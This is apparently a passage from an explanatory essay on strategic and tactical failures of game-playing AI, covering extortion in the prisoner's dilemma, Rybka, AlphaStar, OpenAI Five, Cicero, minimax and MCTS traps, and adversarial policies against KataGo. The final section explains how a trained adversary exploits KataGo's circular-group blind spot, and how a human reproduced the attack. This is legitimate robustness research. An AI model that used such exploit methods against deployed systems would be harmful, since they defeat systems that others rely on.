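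*Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), a legal article, recounts that the generous rule, ZDGTFT-2, had the highest total score. In the Edge exchange, Dyson pointed out that ZDGTFT-2 scored high but won few matches, while EXTORT-2 won many and scored low. EXTORT-2 may not have won the most matches, because the entries listed in the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* include always-defect, which can never lose a match.

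The difference in match wins follows from the equations. ZDGTFT-2 could outscore its opponent only if both averaged more than 3 points a round, but the two players can total at most 6. EXTORT-2 could fall behind only if both averaged less than 1, but they always total at least 2. So in a long match ZDGTFT-2 never wins and EXTORT-2 never loses. Their total scores, however, depend on the other entries.

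In a large population, evolution rewards total payoff rather than beating one's neighbour, so Dyson's conclusion that the rule with the best score was the worst for evolution does not hold there. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin found that generous rules can replace any non-cooperative rule of the same family in all but the smallest populations. The simpler rules show why population size matters. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns less than they do, because it scores 5 points fewer than each opponent and has nobody to cooperate with. But if everyone plays everyone else once, two tit-for-tat players outearn each of up to 391 defectors, because the 600 points each gets from their one match outweigh their small losses to the defectors.

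Results with human players are mixed. Hilbe et al. (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 people each play one computer program throughout. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, which scored below theirs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners in that study earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. A likely reason is that people see no point in punishing an opponent they know is a program.

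### When winning matches pays

A player's score in a match is half the points the two players earn together, plus half the margin between them:

own score = (joint total + margin) / 2

Always-defect beats tit-for-tat 204 to 199, for a joint total of 403 points. Two tit-for-tat players tie at 600 each, for a joint total of 1,200. A player wins a match by outscoring its opponent, but if it gets ahead by shrinking the joint total, it can finish with fewer points than players who tie.

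In a zero-sum game the players' combined score is fixed, so an agent can only score more by increasing its margin. It therefore takes several matches for an agent to win most of them and still score fewer points overall than its opponents, for example by winning nine by 1 point and losing the tenth by 100.

A tactical gain is a strategic mistake only if it lowers the agent's later score, so the conflict also disappears when there is no later round in which the opponent can respond. In a one-round game, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true in the last round of a longer match. An agent that knows when the match will end can cooperate with tit-for-tat for 199 rounds and then defect, winning 602 to 597 and scoring 2 points more than it would by cooperating to the end.

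An extra payment for being more competitive can also make extortioners harder for opponents to discipline, as the title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* indicates.

Some rules do well on both measures. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* searched the deterministic rules that remember three rounds and found that a tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a learned rule that remembers two rounds, beats a wide range of opponents and still earns high payoffs. Of the 204 rules studied in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, those that won the most matches extorted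 their opponents and got stuck in mutual defection, whereas the highest scorers did not extort each other. Good players seem to recognise when a local win is worth taking, which is strategic competence in the sense used here.

### Programs that won fights and lost games

Always-defect shows that winning local contests can hurt an agent overall, but it is hardly a capable agent, and a more skilled one might notice this and adapt. Programs that play complex games are a better test. Chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are all zero-sum, so the local contests are the captures and battles within a game.

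*Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a 2008 game in which the American grandmaster beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, with three minutes per side for all moves. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board. He then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces, so Rybka was ahead on material but had no way through. Rybka pushed a pawn to prevent a draw, which players can claim after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, and this opened the position. Rybka was very short of time and missed a defensive set-up. Nakamura promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

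Rybka's trouble can fairly be blamed on weak strategy. It won the contest for material but misjudged what the material was worth in a blocked position, like the piece-counting player in the earlier chess example. Refusing the draw made sense because it rated its position as winning. The missed defence is better described as a tactical error under time pressure.

The game is also a selected example. CK01008, who watched these contests, recalls in the blog post *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer* that masters found such methods by trial and error and often only drew, but admits the memory is shaky. Developers have since changed how engines evaluate positions. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, added a neural network for this purpose in 2020.

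StarCraft players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro", which roughly correspond to strategy and tactics. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* notes that TLO was not playing the race he specialises in. On 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced these results, MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live exhibition game.

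According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, AlphaStar relied on a mass of one unit type, the Stalker, in the game it lost to MaNa. MaNa scouted this and built an overpowering army of Immortals. This suggests that AlphaStar controlled its units well but had a poor plan. However, the program that lost was a different one from those that had won. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the winning agents could observe all visible units on the map at once. The exhibition version was a prototype that had to move a camera like a human player and had trained for only seven days. MaNa had also already played five games against AlphaStar. One reader commenting on the TL.net report suspected that a transport ship had thrown off the program's plan. If so, the loss may have been a tactical failure to deal with a raid.

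DeepMind attributed the ten wins to better macro and micro decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute against MaNa's 390, but DeepMind later clarified that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than the humans'. Those bursts could have won battles despite poor plans. One loss by a modified program can't establish whether its strategy was weak. The version DeepMind published in *Nature* later that year used the camera and had a limit on its rate of actions. It also trained against "exploiter" agents, which were meant to find its weaknesses, and reached the game's Grandmaster level with all three races.

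The case for weak strategy is stronger for OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. OpenAI Five lost two games to professionals at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2018. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It attributes the end of the first game, against the team paiN Gaming, to "high-level strategic pushes by human players".

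TechSpot's *Human Dota 2 pros beat OpenAI bots at The International* reports that OpenAI Five made more kills than the human team paiN and still lost. Kills bring gold, which buys upgrades, but PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* explains that teams also get gold from neutral targets and destroying objectives. Repeatedly killing weak support heroes is therefore worth less than it looks. Five also made tactical errors. TechSpot mentions that it cast powerful spells with few or no opponents nearby.

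*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a style that fits these losses. Early in training, Five prioritised large group fights over gathering resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead, but it had no way to recover once it fell behind, and its losses often lasted more than 45 minutes. During training, Five got rewards for events such as deaths and collecting resources as well as for winning, which Berner and colleagues think probably influenced its style.

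They also ran an experiment on how far ahead rewards count. For a discount rate γ, they measured the time horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. They took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, which were 6 to 12 minutes. This is more direct evidence than any single loss, because the experimenters changed the weight on later rewards and measured the effect on winning. A longer horizon may also have improved Five's tactics, though, since some fights take a while to pay off.

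A few of the decisions in the 2018 games were not Five's own. A third party chose its heroes, and hand-written scripts set the order in which the heroes bought items. Six days before the first game, OpenAI had replaced each hero's invulnerable courier with a single vulnerable one for the team. The extra couriers had delivered the healing items that sustained Five's constant attacks, but OpenAI doesn't believe that the change caused the losses. Earlier that month, Five had lost the third game of a benchmark match it had already won (OpenAI, 2018). The audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for Five in that game, so the defeat is weak evidence about its judgement.

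Later in training, Five learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of those wins came from games the humans abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. Superhuman Go programs have also had exploitable weaknesses.

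### Cicero's victories

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets simultaneously, so they need allies to do well. Meta's program Cicero (2022) writes its messages with a language model and chooses its moves with a separate planning system. People sometimes describe it as a skilled tactician with poor strategy. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested its diplomacy in 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other seats (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024).

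To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before negotiations and compared them with the final orders. An attempt succeeded if the other player made a suggested move that they hadn't planned. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%. Humans also deliberately lied to Cicero more often (273 of about 5,150 messages) than to each other (45 of about 2,280). They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other humans' messages. But by the study's automatic measure, Cicero broke its commitments less often than the humans did.

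Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Cicero was probably the stronger player, though, because it also finished with more territory than humans on average in each of the seven starting positions.

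Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to this. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

Cicero won even though it was weaker than humans at one part of strategic competence, changing what other players are willing to do. Games usually had 14 turns of movement, with ten minutes for each. This short format may have helped Cicero, because a player with few loyal allies is at less risk when the game ends soon. Players who had met Cicero before were better at identifying it, so poor persuasion might hurt it more in a long series against the same people.

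## How can a strong strategist overlook a short losing line?

Rybka won material against Nakamura but misjudged what it was worth. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by judging positions well and then losing to a line only a few moves long. Game-playing programs are good for studying this failure because researchers know exactly how these programs combine evaluation with lookahead and can count the positions they examine. Of the two main search methods, minimax overlooks losses just beyond its search depth, while Monte Carlo tree search can overlook even a loss well within its reach.

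### Minimax and the horizon

Minimax search carries out the calculation from the small chess tree to a fixed depth. Programmers count depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The program evaluates the positions at that depth and works back to the start, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, gives the usual form of a handwritten evaluation:

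h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Each f is a feature of position s, such as material balance or king safety, and each c is a weight. The formula describes a quiet position, so the program relies on search to find captures and threats.

With 30 moves available each turn, six plies lead to 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number the program must examine by skipping lines that cannot affect the result. For example, once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, for w moves per turn and an even depth d, the number falls from w^d to 2w^(d/2) − 1, which is 53,999 here. Because pruning does not change the result, a minimax program still finds every forced checkmate within its depth, even if it evaluates positions terribly.

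A chess program can miss a loss that lies just past its search depth. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described the "horizon effect", in which the evaluation and the rule for stopping the search interact to cause unpredictable errors. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from his doctoral thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns are certain to capture a white bishop, but programs of the time looked only about three plies ahead.

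Suppose a program playing White searches three plies and counts a pawn as 1 point and a bishop as 3. Black is about to capture White's trapped bishop. After any quiet white move, Black takes it and the score is −3. But if White pushes a pawn to attack Black's queen, Black has to respond and takes the pawn, White makes another move, and the search stops at −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn. Black then takes the bishop on the fourth ply, leaving White down 4 points instead of 3. On its next turn the program may find another pawn to throw away. This fits Tony Marsland's definition, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, in which delaying moves hide an inevitable loss beyond the horizon and make the position worse.

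The usual remedy is quiescence search. If the position is "noisy" when the search reaches its fixed depth, for instance because a capture is pending, the program continues until it reaches a quiet one. Many programs also search a ply deeper after checks and captures. Plaat notes that such extensions can grow too large in positions with many possible captures, so programmers have to tune them.

These remedies extend the horizon but don't remove it, and they depend on recognising which positions are noisy. In the earlier example, neither White's fatal rook move nor Black's checkmate is a capture, so a program that looked one ply ahead and then followed only captures would still value the rook move at 0.90. It would have to try checks as well to find the checkmate.

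### Sampling instead of searching everything

Minimax never worked well in Go, which has too many moves for a deep search and for a long time had no good evaluation function. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT ("Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees"), which became the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT is based on a problem in which a gambler has to divide coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that have had few tries but might be better.

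UCT starts with only the current position and repeats three steps:

1. Selection. From each position s already in the tree, the program follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(ln n(s) / n(s, a)), until it reaches a position it has not visited.
2. Evaluation. It estimates the value R of the new position and adds the position to the tree. The original method is a playout, in which both sides make random moves until the game ends. A handwritten formula or a neural network can provide R instead.
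3. Update. It includes R in the average of every move on the path, by adding (R − Q)/n to each average Q, where n is the new number of visits.

Q(s, a) is the average result of move a so far, n(s) is the number of visits to s, and n(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried a in s. The square root is large for moves with few tries, and the constant c sets its weight. On the opponent's turns, the program picks the move with the lowest value of Q minus the weighted square root. When time runs out, it plays the move with the best average.

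Minimax and UCT can give very different values to a move that loses to only one reply. Suppose a move allows 30 replies. One is checkmate, and the other 29 give an average result of 0.6 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Minimax values the move at −1. After trying each reply once, UCT values it at (29 × 0.6 − 1)/30, or about 0.55.

UCT corrects this over time, because the selection rule keeps sending the opponent back to the checkmate. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, worked out how long such corrections take. If a move has an average of q after n visits and every later visit returns +1, its average reaches a target τ after

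n(τ − q) / (1 − τ)

more visits. In the example, the opponent's average is −0.55 after 30 visits, so it takes 434 more to reach 0.9. If the program had discovered the checkmate only after 3,000 visits with the same average, it would need 43,400 more. The later a search finds its mistake, the more it has to undo.

This calculation also assumes that the refutation looks good as soon as the program tries it, which is true of checkmate in one. But if the opponent needs three accurate moves, the first will look ordinary until the search has found the other two, so the selection rule gives the program little reason to return to it.

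Ramanujan and colleagues tested this in artificial game trees where the losing move looked better at first. Its continuations averaged 0.5, against 0 for the winning move. When the first samples were misleading, the search algorithm UCT took an average of 148 iterations to settle on the winning move if both the winning plan and the refutation of the losing move were short. It took 3,800 if the refutation lay deep in the tree.

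Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT converges on the best move as its search grows without limit. The Chess Programming Wiki's *UCT* page accordingly presents it as a remedy for a flaw in simpler Monte Carlo methods, which may favour a losing move if only one or a few replies refute it. But a program in a real game has to move after a limited search, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will avoid such a move.

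### Shallow traps in chess

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured how often short losing lines occur in chess and whether UCT detects them. If a player's move lets the opponent force a win in k moves, they call the resulting position a level-k trap. Their formal definition counts only the opponent's moves, but they also say that a minimax search of k + 1 plies from before the mistake finds the trap, so in the experiments k must count moves by both sides. White's rook move leads to a level-1 trap. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies and the opponent wins.

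The researchers checked positions from 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies for traps of up to level 5. At ply 47, about 12% of the positions had one. A program without a reliable way to detect traps would therefore face them regularly over a long game, although the grandmasters didn't necessarily fall into them and many of the losing moves were probably obvious.

They then gave UCT as much search as minimax would need to find the trap, measured in positions examined, and compared its values for different moves. Each row in this table comes from one board:

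| Trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for minimax's preferred move | UCT's value for the losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

The true value of the losing move is −1 in every row. On the level-5 board, UCT put it at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, a difference of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to +1. The values show that UCT had not detected that one of the moves lost by force. It still ranked the losing move below its preferred move on all four boards, so it would have avoided these traps, but four boards are too few to estimate how often it would fall into one.

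For stronger evidence, Ramanujan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they started UCT in the trap itself, so that it couldn't neglect the position, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. For the level-3 trap, UCT's estimate quickly fell to −1. For traps at level 5 and above, it generally stayed above −0.15, although UCT did find the level-7 win in some runs after about five times minimax's effort. Lack of depth doesn't explain this, because UCT spent nearly 70% of its time in the level-5 trap on positions more than five plies deep, and nearly 95% in the level-7 trap on positions more than seven plies deep.

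The crude judgement of random playouts does not fully explain such oversights. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the playouts with the evaluation from the program GNU Chess. With only 1,000 iterations, the new version scored 96.5% against a version with playouts and 10,000 iterations. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search. Since both used the same evaluation, the new version's relative weakness must come from how it searched.

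The same paper describes "soft traps", where the wrong move gives the opponent a large advantage instead of a forced win. The researchers looked for positions where minimax searches of two and eight plies gave significantly different values for the best move, and found at least one such position in 52% of 50 grandmaster games. In one position they analyse, Black is in check and the two-ply search moves the king into the corner. White then pushes a pawn and traps a rook, and Black has to give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. The eight-ply search finds a pawn move that prevents this.

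Ramanujan and colleagues argue that traps explain why UCT did well in Go and badly in chess. Chess can end suddenly because of one piece, while Go depends on territory across the whole board. This explanation is plausible, but they counted traps only in chess. Go has tactical fights, such as ladders, in which one wrong move loses a large group, and these would qualify as soft traps.

### Why averaging hides a refutation

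Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built a family of artificial games that makes the cause clearer. In these "critical win-loss games", every position is a win for one player or the other, and each offers b moves. A player in a losing position has only losing moves. In a winning position, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. A winning player therefore can't go wrong when γ = 0, but has exactly one right move when γ = 1.

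The expected share of a winning player's moves that keep the win is therefore

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

Suppose White is winning and compares a right move with a wrong one. After the right move, every reply by Black leaves White winning. After the wrong move, Black is winning, but only a share k of Black's replies keep that win, and the rest leave White winning. So the share of positions that White wins after Black's reply is 1 for the right move and 1 − k for the wrong one, a difference of k.

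Each further ply multiplies the difference by k. If White wins a share x at some depth and is to move there, White's share one ply lower is kx, because only White's wins can continue as wins and a share k of them do. If Black is to move, the same reasoning applied to Black's wins gives White a share of 1 − k(1 − x). In both cases, a change in x changes the result by k times as much, so the difference is k² after two plies and k³ after three.

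Chess players often have around 30 moves. With b = 30 and γ = 1, k is 1/30, or about 0.033, and one can count the positions directly:

| Plies below White's move | Positions | White wins after the right move | White wins after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| 2 | 900 | 30 | 29 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 26,130 | 26,129 |

At every depth, the right move leads to exactly one more winning position than the wrong move. White wins about 97% or 3% of the positions, depending almost entirely on whose turn it is. An agent that judged the two moves by averaging over the positions three plies later would rate them almost equally, even if it judged each position perfectly. A minimax search with the same perfect judgement would need to look only one ply below the wrong move to find the one reply that beats White.

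Good judgement can miss a short loss when it relies on an average over continuations. That average is a fair estimate of how a position usually turns out, which is useful most of the time. But here White's wrong move usually turns out well only because most of Black's replies are mistakes, and a competent opponent won't make them.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also give a closed formula for the share of positions that a winning player still wins 2d plies later. As printed, it has an exponent of 2d + 2 where the recursion gives 2d. At d = 0 the printed version comes to 2 − k, which is impossible because it is more than 1 whenever k is below 1. The correct formula is

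f(2d) = k^(2d) + (1 − k^(2d)) / (1 + k)

This equals 1 at d = 0, as it should. Both versions approach 1/(1 + k) as d grows, and the argument about deep trees uses only that limit, so the misprint doesn't affect it.

The difference after three plies depends heavily on the critical rate, γ. With 30 moves per turn, it is about 0.14 at γ = 0.5, 0.002 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00004 at γ = 1. To measure critical rates in chess, the researchers sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games, some from random play and some from strong play, with about 20,000 positions in each sample. They used deep Stockfish searches to decide who was winning before and after each move. About 40–50% of the positions had critical rates above 0.9.

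That figure probably overstates how unforgiving chess is. The method ignores draws and counts any positive score as a win, so a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as turning a win into a loss. The rate also measures only how many moves are wrong, while difficulty depends as well on how long it takes to see why. Many critical positions are easy for people, such as those where a queen is under attack and all but one or two moves lose it.

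### When more search makes the choice worse

If averages become less informative with depth, searching longer might lead to worse moves. Researchers first found this effect, called lookahead pathology, in minimax in the early 1980s. Minimax takes the highest or lowest of many noisy estimates, which tends to pick out those with large errors, and each further ply repeats this. Plaat says the pathology is uncommon in practice. A 2010 analysis by Dana Nau and colleagues, which Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise, found it most pronounced in games with many possible moves per turn, coarse evaluations and neighbouring positions with unrelated values. Neighbouring chess positions usually have similar values, since a player who is a rook ahead tends to stay a rook ahead.

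Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT can suffer from it too. Their theorem applies to critical win-loss games with γ = 1 and a search of N positions, if the exploration constant satisfies

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

This holds even if the program is given the true value of every position it visits. With such a large c, the exploration term outweighs any difference between averages, so UCT spreads its visits evenly and fills the tree level by level. The averages of the right and wrong moves then converge. In a completely filled tree, the right move would still be one win ahead on each level, but random variation in a half-filled level easily outweighs that lead, so the program ends up choosing at random. It would have chosen correctly if it had stopped after evaluating each available move once.

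For a search of 1,000 positions, the theorem applies only if c is at least about 8,500, far above the 0.4 that Ramanujan and colleagues used in their chess experiments. With c that large, the program in effect searches without using its own results.

The experiments are more relevant to real programs. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and compared UCT's accuracy after 10 iterations with its accuracy after up to 100,000. They gave the algorithm imperfect evaluations that imitated the spread of Stockfish's scores for won and lost positions. At γ = 1, more search made UCT's choices worse regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves per turn or the type of evaluation. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per turn and a high exploration constant, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

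Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because minimax also got worse with depth in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. It is unclear whether UCT gets worse with more search in any real game. Each artificial game has the same critical rate throughout, while in chess the rates 36 plies into the game cluster near 0 and 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave real games to future work and advise users to plot performance against search time before relying on UCT.

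### Repairs and learned networks

The UCT programs in the trap experiments had no learned network, and some later improvements don't need one either. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) describes several. In MCTS-Solver, the program records when a position is a proven win or loss and passes the proof up the tree separately from the averages. One proven refutation then settles a move's value, however many good results the move has had. Other programs run shallow minimax searches inside the tree.

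Lanctot and colleagues added a second value to each position, which they computed by minimax from a handwritten evaluation. Their program selects moves by a weighted mix:

(1 − α) × average result + α × minimax value

In Breakthrough, the first player to get a piece across the board wins, and traps are a known problem for Monte Carlo search. With α = 0.4, a version of the program that used minimax values won 82.3% of its games against the same program without them.

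Averaging is still useful because a random playout is so noisy that the lowest of 30 results is more likely to be bad luck than a real refutation. Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, found that in the board game Mancala, minimax updates worked better than averages if the program had a reasonable evaluation. When it used playouts, averages worked better for positions with few visits and minimax for those with many. So a program needs less averaging when it can judge single positions more accurately.

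A separate check for short traps also takes fairly little computation. With 30 moves per turn and ideal alpha-beta pruning, ruling out level-1 traps requires evaluating 59 final positions, level-3 traps 1,799 and level-5 traps 53,999. Level-7 traps require about 1.6 million, because every two extra plies multiply the number of positions by about 30.

The larger change was the learned network. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that AlphaZero, a program that learns entirely by playing against itself, uses a network that estimates the value of each position and produces a "policy prior", which rates how promising each move is. The value estimate replaces the playout, and the prior directs the search towards promising moves.

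A good prior can make refutations much easier to find. Suppose it narrows each player's choice from 30 moves to 3 and always keeps the right one. In a critical win-loss game with γ = 1, k rises from 1/30 to 1/3, and the difference between right and wrong moves two plies later rises from 1/900 to 1/9. But if the prior rates the refutation very low, the program will rarely look at it. How well the prior protects against such oversights depends on the network's training, and even superhuman networks still blunder.

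### How far training can replace search

If a network could recognise every trap without looking ahead, it wouldn't need to search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training and search can substitute for each other in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the 9×9 board, he varied how many positions the program could search before each move, from 1 to 512.

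For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program could play equally well with about 15 times less computation during play. A program that needed to search 512 positions per move would need only about 34 after ten times as much training, and about 2 after a hundred times as much. The trade-off continues until the search contains a single position and the network chooses moves without looking ahead. The best agents, searching 64 positions per move, were on a par with a program that plays 9×9 Hex perfectly.

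Jones was surprised that the exchange was so even, because he had expected a small amount of computation during play to replace a much larger amount in training. He reasoned that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. On the other hand, training is done once and reduces the search needed at every later move, so which one uses less computation overall depends on how many games the program will play.

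The trade-off between training and search may differ in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but warn that their results might not carry over to Go, chess and shogi, which have far more moves and different ways of winning. Search might help more in a game with many traps than it does in Hex, although none of these studies tested that directly.

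How Jones measured strength also matters. He used Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another, and calculated them from matches between his own agents. An agent that loses a tenth of its games because it plays slightly worse throughout could have the same rating as one that loses a tenth because it overlooks one particular kind of trap. Extra training could therefore appear to have fully replaced search even if the agent still overlooked the trap. But an opponent who knew about the trap and could steer the game towards it would beat that agent far more than a tenth of the time.

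## What blunders do superhuman Go and chess programs make?

The Go program KataGo had a weakness of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary plays Go about as well as a novice, but it won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one iteration of the tree search, and the researchers estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players.

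### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo learned by playing against itself, like AlphaZero, and searches in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat it, using this method with two changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. This required running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not inspecting its internals. An untrained adversary would lose every game, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo and gradually moved to later versions and deeper searches.

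The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules gave the adversary more points. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but KataGo went on to lose by 86. A hard-coded rule against passing early stopped the attack completely.

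The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo without the patch and 95.7% with it. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary twice. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of Go skill can describe all three results.

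### The circular group

The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. A human player can count the loop's liberties, the empty points next to it, and see that they are running out. The usual remedies are to connect the loop to another group or to capture some of the stones around it.

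KataGo's network rates groups that form a loop as very safe, whatever their real situation. Its creator, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information about liberties around the loop and cannot detect when that information has returned to a point already counted. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one stone, or of two neighbouring ones, so that the loop was closed in one position and broken in the other. The two positions had the same best moves and their scores differed by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. This is good evidence that the loop itself triggers the error, though it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

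In *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, team member Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player, annotates a typical loss. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move:

- By move 9, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90%. Pelrine agrees that a human in a high-level match would have a large advantage here.
- On move 20, White starts to build a small group that any normal player would consider dead. White's other stones stay near the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.
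- From move 74, White uses the dead stones to help surround a black group in the top left, which has looped round them. This takes more than a hundred moves.
- At move 189, Black can still save the group with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
- The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

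One sentence on the page attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black makes the odd-numbered moves, so the decisive error was KataGo's own.

Move 189 was a critical decision in the sense used here, and KataGo got it wrong for a tactical reason, although White's encirclement took so long that one could call the failure strategic. All of KataGo's bad decisions in that part of the board depended on one wrong answer to a bounded question, whether White could capture the group. It evaluated the rest of the board well enough to build an enormous lead.

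In most of its losses, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254 and below 1% again at move 272, and Black captured White's group on the next move.

An early, weaker version of KataGo held out better against one of the adversary's earlier attacks, but the researchers don't think it understood the danger. It seems to have made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. The stronger version had learned not to waste moves in areas it rated as safe.

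### The same attack by hand

Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played it without a computer's help. Pelrine is a Go expert, so this doesn't show that any amateur could do it. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the same server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, although a human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, even when they used 100,000 search visits per move.

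The adversary did much worse against unfamiliar programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, probably in part because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine understood the strategy and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did. Other players have since used it against several top programs.

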